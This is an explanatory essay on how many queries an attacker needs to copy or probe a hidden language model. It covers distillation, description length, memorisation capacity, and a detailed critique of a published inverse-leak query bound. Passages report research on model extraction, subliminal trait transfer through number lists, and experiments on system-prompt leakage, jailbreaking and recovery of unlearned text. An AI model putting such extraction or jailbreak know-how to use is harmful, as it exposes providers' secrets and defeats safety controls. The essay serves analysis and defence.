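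A distillation run works the same way. For each answer, one can subtract the teacher's surprisal from the student's, measured before the student trains on that answer. The expected sum of these differences is at least the information that the answers revealed. A provider could estimate this upper limit on the information by training its own student on the answers it sold to a customer. The inequality holds on average over the hidden models that the copier considers possible, so one run with one teacher gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed limit.

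Haussler and Opper also report an older result that, for smooth families with D adjustable parameters and under some further conditions, the information approaches (D/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant as the number of observations n grows. For a coin with an unknown bias, D is 1, so going from a thousand tosses to a million adds only about 5 bits, an average of 0.000005 bits for each of the 999,000 extra tosses. If the coin is nearly fair, the surprisal of each toss stays close to 1 bit throughout.

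### A description of the student in bits

The sum of KL divergences also appears in a method for measuring how many bits it takes to describe a trained model, the other number in the query bound. The method improves on an older one called prequential coding. In prequential coding, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the first batch of training data, using as many bits as its surprisal under the current model. Both then train on that batch and repeat the process with the next. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained model, and the total number of bits sent equals the area under the loss curve.

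Most of those bits describe the random details of the data. A common way to estimate the model's share is to subtract the surprisal of the same data under the finished model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved that the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, provided that the finished model fits its training labels almost perfectly. A language model trained on each token once is far from fitting them that well, so for such a model the difference is only a rough estimate.

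*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids using bits to specify the random details of the training data. The student can train on any batch that the teacher might equally well have written, so it doesn't need one specific batch.

1. The sender and the receiver agree on an untrained student, a training rule and the seed of a random number generator. Only the sender has the teacher.
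2. Using the seed, both can generate the same numbered list of candidate batches from the current student.
3. The sender picks one candidate, using a rule that makes the chosen batch distributed exactly as if the teacher had written it.
4. The sender transmits only the number of that candidate. This takes about as many bits as the KL divergence from teacher to student, plus a small overhead.
5. The receiver regenerates the chosen batch, both sides train the student on it, and they return to step 2.

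In the mail sorter example, the choice in step 3 can work as follows. The student proposes labels with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the sender wants to match the teacher's probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The sender always accepts "personal" and accepts each of the other labels with probability 2/3. This produces the teacher's distribution exactly, and the sender accepts the first proposal 80% of the time. For a single label, the overhead of sending a number is far larger than the 0.03 bits of KL divergence, but Qiu and colleagues used batches of more than 100,000 tokens, which made the overhead negligible.

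The experiments used models with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens. One model learned web text character by character, another learned it in ordinary tokens, and a third learned small greyscale images pixel by pixel. The KL divergence per token was one to two orders of magnitude below the cross-entropy, which is the surprisal that makes up the prequential code's length. The prequential code was longer than the parameters stored at 32 bits each. The requential code took less than 4 bits per parameter on all three datasets, or less than 0.2 bits per training token.

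Qiu and colleagues train their compute-optimal models on 20 tokens per parameter. The code for these models is about 1 bit per parameter, and this figure falls as the models get larger. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones took fewer bits to describe, over a hundredfold range of parameter counts. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how many bits a copy of a given quality requires.

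### Why the code length is not a lower bound

Putting these figures into the query bound only recovers the length of Qiu and colleagues' training run. One bit per parameter divided by 0.05 bits per token gives 20 tokens per parameter, which is how long they trained. The code length is the sum of the KL divergences over the run, so dividing it by the average KL divergence always returns the number of tokens in that run.

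The code's length is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to describe one particular student, and a shorter description may exist. A lower bound has to show that every adequate copy needs at least some number of bits. Qiu and colleagues shortened the code by averaging the teacher over recent training steps, and by periodically resetting the teacher to the current student and retraining it until it regained its earlier loss. They expect better choices of teacher to shorten the code substantially further. The code also includes bits for whatever the student learned early in training and later forgot.

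The figures don't carry over directly to copying a commercial model, either. In the experiments, the teacher began as an identical copy of the student and trained alongside it, so the two stayed similar. A commercial model has usually finished training before the copier sends the first query. The prequential estimate, which Finzi and colleagues treat as an approximation to requential coding with a fixed teacher, was typically several times larger than the requential estimate. The code also describes the student, not the teacher, so we can't tell from its length how many bits a closer copy would take.

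No one sent a model this way, because finding the right candidate takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the KL divergence. At 0.05 bits per token, a batch of half a million tokens has a divergence of about 26,000 bits, so it would take roughly 2^26,000 attempts. Qiu and colleagues instead sampled the training data directly from the teacher, which has the same statistical effect, and added up the divergences. Their experiments were therefore ordinary distillation from sampled tokens, plus a count of the bits an ideal sender would have needed.

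Proving that a particular network takes many bits to describe also faces a general obstacle. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that every formal system of mathematics has some limit L such that it cannot prove that any specific string needs a program longer than L bits. They say L is usually no more than a few thousand. So nobody can prove that the weights of a given model require a billion bits, even if they do. The query bound avoids this problem because it counts the models on a list and doesn't require any one of them to be complicated.

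### Surprisal as waiting time

Surprisal also determines how many queries it takes on average to make a language model produce a particular text, which is a different problem from extracting or distilling the model. If the model writes the text with probability p on each independent attempt, the text first appears after 1/p attempts on average. A text with surprisal s bits has p = 2^−s, so it takes 2^s attempts on average.

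After n attempts, the chance that the text has appeared at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses this relation to measure how easily a model reproduces its training data, based on the number of queries needed to obtain a given passage with a given probability. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) considers a text with a probability of 10⁻²¹, which is a surprisal of about 70 bits. A 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second.

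Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, used waiting time to define a security standard for language models that customers access over the internet. A service is (l, b)-inextractable if obtaining any protected passage of at least l tokens takes at least 2^b queries on average, whatever method the attacker uses. The value b is the surprisal of the easiest protected passage to extract when the attacker uses the best possible prompt and settings.

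The settings matter because some services let customers restrict sampling to the k most probable tokens and raise the temperature until those k are almost equally likely. A token that the model ranks in place r can then have a probability as high as 1/r, even if its original probability was much lower. If a passage has 50 tokens, 45 of which the model ranks first and five second, its probability in the worst case is 1/2⁵, so b is at most 5 and the passage takes about 32 attempts to generate. This worst case assumes an attacker who already knows the passage and adjusts k for every token, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

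None of this limits someone who wants to copy the model, because a copier can learn from whatever text the model returns. A copier needs only one query to get a 1,000-token reply to train on, even if the reply has a surprisal of 1.5 bits per token and getting exactly the same reply again would take about 2^1,500 queries.

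## How many bits a copy needs

The numerator of the query bound is the number of bits the copier must learn about the hidden model. Four quantities could be taken as this number, and for a single model they can differ by a factor of more than a million.

| Quantity | What it counts | For a model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Stored size | Parameters times bits per parameter | 112 billion bits at 16 bits each |
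| Memorisation capacity | Random facts that training can put into the parameters | About 14 to 25 billion bits |
| Description length of the function | Length of the shortest program with the same outputs | Nobody can compute it, but the stored size plus some code is an upper limit |
| Missing bits | What the copier doesn't know yet | From zero upwards, depending on the copier |

Only the missing bits belong in the bound. The other three are useful because they limit how many bits can be missing.

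### What the parameters can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts fit into a language model's parameters. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies with random birth dates, universities, employers and other details. Because the details were random, Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate the minimum number of bits a model needed to reproduce them as accurately as it did. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and models trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

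In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token has 11 bits of entropy, so each sequence has 704, and general knowledge doesn't help to predict it. The researchers measured memorisation by subtracting the surprisal of the sequences under the trained model from their total entropy. The amount memorised grew with the number of sequences and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They regard this as a lower bound on memorisation capacity, since training may not find the best parameters. Their models for this experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to models with billions is an extrapolation.

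In one extreme case, the query bound follows directly from memorisation capacity. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model is full of random facts, at 2 bits per parameter, and the copier knows none of them. A copy that reproduces all the facts contains 14 billion bits that the copier could only have got from the model's answers. At 10 bits per answer, that takes at least 1.4 billion queries. Real language models learn mostly from text that others can also read, so we can infer little from this case about a copier who has read that text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the relation between parameters and stored facts in reverse, to estimate a hidden model's parameter count from the facts it can reproduce.

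### What symmetry, precision and tolerance remove

Different parameters can compute the same function, so specifying the function takes fewer bits than specifying the parameters. Reordering neurons accounts for very little of the difference. Take a hidden layer of 16 neurons that reads the 784 pixels of a small image, much like the network that Jagielski and colleagues copied. Its 12,544 weights occupy about 400,000 bits at 32 bits each. The neurons can be put in any of 16! orders without changing the output, so ignoring their order saves log₂(16!), or about 44 bits, which is 0.01% of the total. The weights into and out of each ReLU can also be rescaled without changing the output, which saves roughly one number per neuron, or at most another 512 bits. In wider networks, reordering saves an even smaller fraction, because the bits saved per neuron grow with the logarithm of the layer's width,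 while the number of weights per neuron usually grows with the width itself.

Excess precision accounts for much more. When Morris and colleagues trained with 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters, memorisation capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Qiu and colleagues' requential code needed only about 1 bit per parameter for some students, although that too is an upper limit on the description length.

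A copier who accepts some errors needs fewer bits still. If a fact has m equally likely values and the copy may be wrong about a share ε of such facts, the requirement per fact is

log₂ m − H(ε) − ε log₂(m − 1)

where H(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. This is Fano's inequality without the rounding, applied to one fact at a time. With 1,024 possible values, accepting 10% errors lowers the requirement from 10 bits to 8.5. With two possible values, it falls from 1 bit to 0.53. The same tolerance therefore saves 15% in one case and 47% in the other.

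### Two copiers, one hidden model

A shop might have a model with 7 billion parameters that has stored, among many other things, the prices of a million products. Each product has one of 1,024 possible prices. One person trying to copy the model starts with an untrained network. Another has last month's version and knows that the shop has since changed only 1,000 prices, and for which products.

The copier with last month's version is missing 1,000 new prices of 10 bits each, or 10,000 bits. If each answer is one price, this copier needs at least 1,000 queries, and 1,000 are enough. The copier with the untrained network is missing everything, so it needs the 1.4 billion queries calculated above if the model is full of facts that the copier can't find elsewhere.

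The two copiers can learn different amounts from the same answer to the same query. An unchanged price gives the first copier 10 bits and the second none, while a changed price gives either copier 10 bits. Prior knowledge therefore reduces both the number of missing bits and the number that most answers leak.

A copier that is missing only a few bits may still need many queries. Suppose the second copier knows that 1,000 prices have changed but not which ones. Identifying those 1,000 products among a million takes about 11,400 more bits, which raises the bound from 1,000 queries to about 2,140. But the copier can ask about only one product at a time, so in the worst case, as in the password problem, it finds the last changed price on the millionth query.

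### Measuring what is missing for a task

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define a version of the missing bits for somebody who wants a skill. It is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use a given model. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so they looked for short programs. Some contained compressed training examples, others a compressed prompt or a small set of additional weights.

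A program of 4,358 bits was enough to bring Olmo3-32B, an open model that had finished only the first stage of its training, to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without such a program, none of the three models tested scored above 29.6%. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, 275 times as many. With the smaller Olmo3-7B, the best program found reached 67.6% if the model had been through that first stage and 1.1% if its parameters were still random.

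The study also applies to a copier who already has last month's version of the model. Other researchers had compressed the difference between a model and its fine-tuned successor to about 1 bit per parameter, or 3 billion bits for a model with 3 billion parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning data can be much smaller. Their GSM8K training set takes up 30 million bits, and anyone with the old model, the data and the exact training procedure can reproduce the new model.

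All these lengths are upper limits that a better method can lower. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reached 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters, or 208 bits, on top of a model with 8 billion. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. When they trained on worked examples instead, they needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same score.

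### When the right answer is available elsewhere

A copier who wants only task accuracy may not need the hidden model at all. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) trained copies of an image classifier on parts of the classifier's training set, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They labelled the images with the hidden model's probabilities, its hard labels, or the dataset's true labels, which require no queries. The copies learned at about the same speed and were about equally accurate in all three cases.

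A copy's accuracy depended mainly on how many of the hidden model's training photographs the copier had. With 10% of the training set, a copy reached 79.21% accuracy, and with half of it 92.09%, compared with 95.54% for the hidden model. Photographs from other sources helped copiers who had little of the original data, but added at most 1.4 percentage points for those who had half.

Such a copier learns little about the hidden model from its answers. For a copier that knows nothing, a label for one of ten classes can carry 3.32 bits. If the copier already knows the right class, and the hidden model is right 95% of the time, the copier is uncertain only about whether the hidden model makes a mistake and, if so, which one. Each label then carries at most 0.44 bits on average. Those bits matter for fidelity, which requires copying the mistakes, but a copier that wants accuracy is better off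 without them.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, found this difference between right and wrong labels in practice. They trained 180 copies of each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using hard labels. The copies reproduced the classifiers' correct labels much better than their mistakes, so the more accurate classifiers were easier to copy with high fidelity.

Oliynyk and colleagues also ran an attack that used none of the original photographs and at most 45,000 queries. Earlier attacks of this sort had needed millions, including one that Shafran and colleagues ran with 20 million. The new attack used images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and two of the three network designs for the copies were already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Researchers call such attacks "data-free", although the generator and the pretrained networks already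 contained a great deal of information about what photographs look like.

### A thousand reasoning traces

Language models provide a more extreme example. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 questions with answers and reasoning traces (the intermediate working) from Google's Gemini. Only about half of the traces ended in a correct answer. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, Qwen's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers also made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Gemini scored 60.0%.

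The traces contained too few bits to have supplied most of what the student knew. They averaged 5,058 tokens, according to *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025), and totaled about 5 million. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most 16.6 bits, so the traces contained at most 84 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a student with 32 billion parameters can hold 64 billion bits, so the traces could have filled about 0.13% of that capacity. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student could already reason after its original training and that the traces activated this ability.

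The figure of 1,000 is the size of the training set, not the number of queries. The researchers first sent Gemini about 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 of them, partly by the length of Gemini's traces. A model trained on the whole pool solved 53.3% of the test problems, one more problem than a model trained on the selected 1,000. A model trained on a random 1,000 solved 36.7%. The test had only 30 problems, so these comparisons are rough.

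The choice also depended on the student, since a trace that teaches one student something new can be useless to another. Muennighoff and colleagues dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) describes a similar filter. It also selects the teacher by briefly fine-tuning the student on each candidate's answers, because the teacher with the best test scores may not be the best for that student.

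Later work has repeated the result with other small sets. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that LIMO, a set of 800 examples, was built by collecting three models' solutions to 2,125 problems and keeping the best. In *MMFineReason* (2026), a student trained on 814 examples scored 70.98% on questions about images, against 73.60% with about a thousand times as much training data. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an extreme case with 10 examples.

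But a thousand traces don't transfer everything a teacher can do. DeepSeek's student, the same size as s1 but trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on the competition problems. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that students kept improving with more traces, and with more varied and harder ones. One explanation is that different parts of the behaviour need different amounts of data. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a model's format and style stopped improving after about 100 examples while its reasoning kept improving.

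Models with similar benchmark scores can also behave differently. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could recover from misleading steps inserted into their reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on LIMO did reasonably well on ordinary problems but was the worst of the models tested at recovering. Some smaller students trained on 600 or 800 examples had similar benchmark scores but differed markedly in how well they recovered.

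### Traits hidden in number lists

Prior knowledge can make an answer informative about something it never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher can pass on a preference through unrelated text. They called this subliminal learning and linked it to a shared starting point for teacher and student. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any answer that contained other text. They then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of these lists without showing it the instruction. In one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its replies about favourite animals, up from 8.9%.

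The lists can reveal the animal because the instruction slightly changes the probability of each number. A copier with the teacher's original model could try each candidate animal, such as "wolf" or "eagle", in the instruction and check which one makes the observed numbers most probable. A copier with an unrelated model can't make this comparison, so it learns nothing about the preference from the same lists.

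Even with the right starting model, training may not bring out the preference. Nief and colleagues got the effect with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the parameters and leaves the originals fixed, but not when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. When they left that prompt out of the test, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. The teacher's lists were no less informative in these cases, so a provider can't conclude that answers leak nothing just because a student trained on them shows no change.

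A student may also learn the information in stages. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students first learned a signal common to several similar traits, and differences between the traits emerged later in training.

### Similar answers from a different model

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, tested whether anyone could tell a student from its teacher. Hasan calls a student indistinguishable from its teacher if every tester in a stated class has a success rate within ε of one half when guessing which of the two wrote an answer. The definition also fixes the prompts, the number of queries and the tester's computing power.

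Hasan wrote 5,000 prompts in ten categories, trained students on the teacher's answers to 4,000 of them and kept 1,000 for testing. In one pair, the teacher was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the student had half a billion. Before training, the student's answers already scored 0.788 for similarity to the teacher's, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The score rose to about 0.834 after 500 answers and 0.862 after 4,000, so most of the improvement came from the first eighth of the queries.

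A third model then acted as judge, choosing which of two answers to the same prompt was the teacher's. Hasan counted only the cases where the judge made the same choice after the answers swapped places. In those cases, it was right 65.8% of the time before distillation and 58.1% afterwards. Even at 58.1%, a majority vote over 101 such pairs would identify the teacher about 95% of the time if the judge's errors were independent.

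The result also depends on the tester. For a pair of Llama models, one trained classifier fell to 49.9% accuracy after distillation, no better than chance, while another reached 54.5% on the same task. A student can therefore pass one test and fail another, and Hasan claims indistinguishability only relative to the testers used. Functional equivalence requires much more, because no tester should find any difference. The copy still lacks the bits that would remove the remaining differences, even if its answers mean much the same as the teacher's.

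### What a provider can estimate

A provider cannot safely set a minimum above zero on the bits a copier needs without assuming something about the copier. The copier might hold a leaked earlier version, a public model trained on much the same text, or answers bought from another customer. If it already has a good enough copy, it needs zero further bits and zero queries. The provider knows its model's stored size and can estimate its memorisation capacity, but neither figure shows how much the copier is missing.

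The provider can make the assumption explicit, for example by considering a copier who starts with a particular public model and constructing a list of hidden models that this copier couldn't tell apart beforehand. If the list has K models and the copier must always identify the right one, log₂ K bits is a valid numerator for that copier and for anyone who knows less. Distilling the public model in-house would show only that a certain number of queries is enough, though it would be easier.

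The provider can also create information that nobody else has. If it teaches its model 1,000 random, secret facts of 10 bits each, any copier without a leaked version is missing at least 10,000 bits and has to extract them through queries to reproduce the facts. A copier who only wants the model's skill at mathematics doesn't need them.

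## The claim that queries scale inversely with bits leaked

Kaneko and Baldwin, whose mistake about adaptive queries came up in the derivation of the query bound, proposed a simpler formula that doesn't require anyone to count candidate models. An attacker wants to learn some hidden property T of a language model. Each query returns a signal Z, which may include the text of the reply, the model's visible reasoning or its logits. I is the mutual information between Z and T, in bits, and ε is the error rate that the attacker will accept. They claim that

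number of queries ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

At an error rate of 1%, the numerator is 6.64 bits, so a leak of 0.1 bits per query would mean at least 67 queries. Doubling the leak would halve that number. To apply the formula, a provider would only have to measure the leak. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both researchers work, recommends using the formula to decide how much a service can disclose under a given query limit. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper as a Spotlight in 2025.

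The formula is not a valid lower bound, because for a yes-or-no property it can give several times as many queries as an attacker needs. No published review or reply seems to have raised this.

### Where the proof fails

The proof has four steps:

1. The uncertainty that remains about T is its entropy H(T) minus the information in the answers. By Fano's inequality, an attacker with error rate ε can have at most h(ε) bits of uncertainty left.
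2. By the chain rule, N answers contain at most N·I bits of information about T.
3. For an error rate of at most ε, h(ε) is less than log₂(1/ε).
4. Therefore N·I ≥ log₂(1/ε).

Steps 1 and 2 together give N·I ≥ H(T) − h(ε). Substituting step 3 gives N·I > H(T) − log₂(1/ε), so the logarithm has a minus sign and step 4 doesn't follow. For a property with two equally likely values, H(T) is 1 bit. At a 1% error rate, the argument proves only that N·I is greater than −5.64, which is true of any attack, including one with no queries.

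The conclusion is also implausible regardless of the algebra. A yes-or-no property has at most 1 bit of entropy, so no series of answers can contain 6.64 bits of information about it.

Suppose a hidden model truthfully answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has the property. One query leaks 1 bit and is enough to find out, but the formula gives a minimum of 6.64 queries, or seven in practice, for a 1% error rate, and 20 for an error rate of one in a million. An attacker who accepts being wrong half the time can toss a coin and send no queries, but the formula still gives a minimum of 1/I.

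Step 2 has a separate flaw, which the secret-table example exposed. The counterexamples here don't depend on it, because the attacker repeats one question. In an earlier version of the paper, posted in October 2025, Kaneko and Baldwin also assumed that the pairs of signal and property were independent across queries, so earlier answers would reveal nothing about the property behind the next one. The conference version drops that assumption but keeps the theorem and the proof.

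### When 40% of the answers are wrong

The formula fails when the model's answers are perfect. To test it on imperfect answers, suppose the model is wrong 40% of the time, independently on each query. Each answer then leaks 0.029 bits, and the formula requires 229 queries for a 1% error rate.

An attacker who takes the majority answer needs 133 queries to be wrong less than 1% of the time. A sequential test, in which the attacker keeps asking until one answer leads the other by 12 votes, needs fewer queries on average. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is correct by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a lead of 12 means odds of about 130 to 1. The correct answer gains 0.2 votes on the other per query on average, and the test ends after about 59 queries on average.

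Kaneko and Baldwin use the same kind of sequential test to argue that their formula is tight. In their second theorem, they state that an attacker who uses this test needs, on average, at most log₂(1/ε)/I queries plus a constant. But in the proof they treat I as the average of the two KL divergences between the answer distributions, one in each direction. With 40% noise, that average is 0.117 bits, four times the leak. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove that one should instead measure the divergence from each distribution to the even mixture of both, as in the example of the two mail sorters.

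In this example, the test finishes in about a quarter of the first theorem's minimum number of queries, so it is a counterexample to that theorem. The second theorem's upper limit still holds.

### A sound minimum for a yes-or-no property

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a valid replacement. Let P be the distribution of everything the attacker sees when the property is present, and Q the distribution when it is absent. In the form used in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the false-alarm rate and the miss rate sum to at least ½·e^(−KL), where KL is the divergence between P and Q in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). If the property is equally likely to be present or absent, the average error is therefore at least ¼·e^(−KL), which is the version in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025).

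The divergence between whole transcripts is the sum of one term per query, even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing earlier answers. Each term compares two fully specified models, so it doesn't depend on what the attacker believes. If the models draw fresh randomness for every answer, the largest divergence that any single query can produce, D, therefore holds as a cap throughout the attack. This avoids the problem with the secret table, and gives

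n ≥ ln(1/(4ε)) / D

With 40% noise, D = 0.2 × ln 1.5 = 0.081 nats, and reaching a 1% error rate takes at least 40 queries. The same minimum applies to the average length of a sequential test. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves a version with a better constant, which raises the minimum from 40 to 44. If the attacker must keep both error rates below ε, the average length must be at least (1 − 2ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε) / D, by a sharper argument from the same divergence. That is 56 queries here, so other tests can't improve much on the one that averages 59.

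| Share of wrong answers | Leak per answer | Kaneko and Baldwin's formula | Bretagnolle–Huber minimum | Majority vote | Sequential test, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.531 bits | 13 | 2 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 40% | 0.029 bits | 229 | 40 | 133 | 59 |

All the figures are for a 1% error rate. When the answers are noiseless, one answer can rule out a possibility completely, so D is infinite and the inequality gives a lower bound of at most one query.

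Many hidden models may share a property. In that case, the bound applies to any pair in which one model has the property and the other lacks it. The pair that is hardest to tell apart gives the highest minimum number of queries.

Fano's inequality also gives a valid minimum for a yes-or-no property, provided that I is a proper cap, but this minimum levels off as the allowed error rate falls. With 40% noise, it is 19 queries for a 10% error rate, 32 for 1% and 35 for one in a million. It never exceeds 35, because the property contains only 1 bit. The Bretagnolle–Huber minimums for the same error rates are 12, 40 and 154. Fano's inequality therefore gives the higher minimum when the attacker tolerates a fairly high error rate, and Bretagnolle–Huber does when the attacker wants near certainty.

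### One model among many

Copying a model means identifying it among many candidates, and for this task the formula errs in the other direction. Kaneko and Baldwin derive the standard result for K candidates, [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1]/I, assuming that the answers are independent once the model is known. They then replace the numerator with log₂(1/ε) whenever that is smaller. At a 1% error rate, it is smaller whenever there are 211 or more candidates.

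The replacement is valid, since any number below a lower bound is also a lower bound, but it makes the bound far smaller. For 2^100 candidates and answers that leak at most 1 bit each, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 98 queries, while the short formula gives 7. Copying the 7-billion-parameter model full of random facts took at least 1.4 billion queries at 10 bits per answer, but the short formula gives a minimum of one.

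Kaneko and Baldwin also extend the formula to a property that can take any value in a range, such as a single weight. They quote a version of Fano's inequality with the numerator (1 − ε) log₂(range/tolerance) − 1.44. They say that log₂(1/ε) dominates as ε goes to zero with the range and tolerance fixed, but the expression contains no such term. With a tolerance of 1/1,024 of the range, the numerator is 8.46 bits at a 1% error rate and never exceeds 8.56. It grows like log₂(1/ε) only if the tolerance shrinks along with ε, which gives the attacker a different and harder task.

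### Why the inverse law nearly holds for weak signals

The number of queries often does rise in inverse proportion to the leak, even though the formula is wrong as a minimum. If each answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the attacker has to average over many of them. Suppose the share of wrong answers rises from 40% to 45%, which halves the margin over guessing. The leak falls to about a quarter, from 0.029 to 0.0072 bits, and the majority vote needs about four times as many answers, 540 instead of 133. Both the leak and the reciprocal of the query count depend on the square of the margin.

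Pensia and colleagues describe a general form of this law. They use the Hellinger divergence, 1 − Σ√(p·q), to measure how far apart two answer distributions p and q are. For two equally likely possibilities that one answer can't easily separate, the number of answers needed is log(1/ε) divided by the Hellinger divergence, up to a constant factor. The leak equals the Hellinger divergence up to another constant factor. With 40% noise, the leak (0.0201 nats), the Hellinger divergence (0.0202) and a quarter of the KL divergence (0.0203) are almost interchangeable.

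Kaneko and Baldwin's formula therefore scales correctly for weak signals and equal odds, but its constant is too large for it to be a minimum. When ε is small, a sequential attacker needs only about a quarter of the queries the formula gives. A provider could divide by four for weak, symmetric noise, but that correction fails for strong signals. With noiseless answers, one query is enough for any error rate, so the formula's logarithmic term no longer applies.

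The law also changes when an attacker needs only a small advantage over guessing. *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) notes that the number of samples then depends on more than the Hellinger divergence.

The formula can be far less accurate when the odds are unequal. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a defect, which shows up in 1% of its answers and never in the answers of a sound model. An inspector who sees no sign of the defect declares the model sound. After 230 queries, the chance of a wrong verdict has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The first answer leaks only about 0.0001 bits, because the defect is unlikely to be present, so the formula gives about 133,000 queries for the same chance of error. When the target error is a fixed fraction of a small prior probability α, Pensia and colleagues' result has α log(1/α) as the numerator instead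 of log(1/ε). With base-2 logarithms, that gives 100 queries here, the right order of magnitude.

Kaneko and Baldwin also describe a sudden drop at zero leakage, from about 1/ε queries when the answers reveal almost nothing to log(1/ε) when they reveal a little. Neither their formula nor the corrected bounds contain this drop. The required number of queries rises smoothly and without limit as the leak shrinks. If the answers are unrelated to the property, no number of queries helps.

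### The experiments

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the inverse relation on seven language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two from the Llama 4 family. They used three tasks:

- **System-prompt leakage.** The attacker tries to recover the developer's hidden instructions to the model.
- **Jailbreaking.** The attacker tries to get a reply that a safety classifier flags as harmful.
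- **Relearning.** The attacker tries to recover a Wikibooks article after the researchers have trained the model to forget it.

They ran all three tasks on the OLMo and Llama models, but only jailbreaking on the other two. For the text-recovery tasks, they counted an attack as successful if the output scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap with the original. They capped each attack at 2,000 queries.

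The attacker could see the reply alone, the reply with the model's reasoning, the reply with logits, or all three. According to Kaneko and Baldwin's abstract, attacks took about a thousand queries with the reply alone, about a hundred with logits added, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin put the extra leak from logits or reasoning at about 0.5 bits per query. Under an inverse law, an extra 0.5 bits can cut the number of queries a hundredfold only if the reply alone leaked about 0.005 bits.

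They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leak, with both axes logarithmic. An exact inverse law gives a straight line with a slope of −1. For adaptive attacks, which revise their queries in response to the answers, the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For non-adaptive attacks, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

The contrast supports the modest claim that extra information helps an attacker only if the attacker uses it. The adaptive slopes don't confirm the formula's constant, because 10/I, 6.64/I and 1.66/I would all give lines with a slope of −1. Kaneko and Baldwin also report that no adaptive attack needed fewer queries than the formula requires. That could also happen if the formula overestimates the minimum and the attacks are inefficient, as practical attacks usually are. They write that no model's adaptive slope differed from −1 at the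 5% significance level, but their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1.

None of the three tasks is model extraction, because the attacker wants a hidden text or a forbidden reply. The measured leak is information about a binary success label, which carries at most 1 bit. A reply containing a complete system prompt may reveal a thousand bits about the prompt, but it reveals at most 1 bit about the label. These figures therefore can't be used as the denominator when estimating how many queries it takes to copy a model.

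### Whether success drives both axes

The theorem concerns a property that is fixed before the attack begins, but the success label depends on what the attacker sends. An attacker who knows for certain that an attempt has failed still has to make another. Such an attack is closer to waiting for a particular text to appear than to identifying a hidden model.

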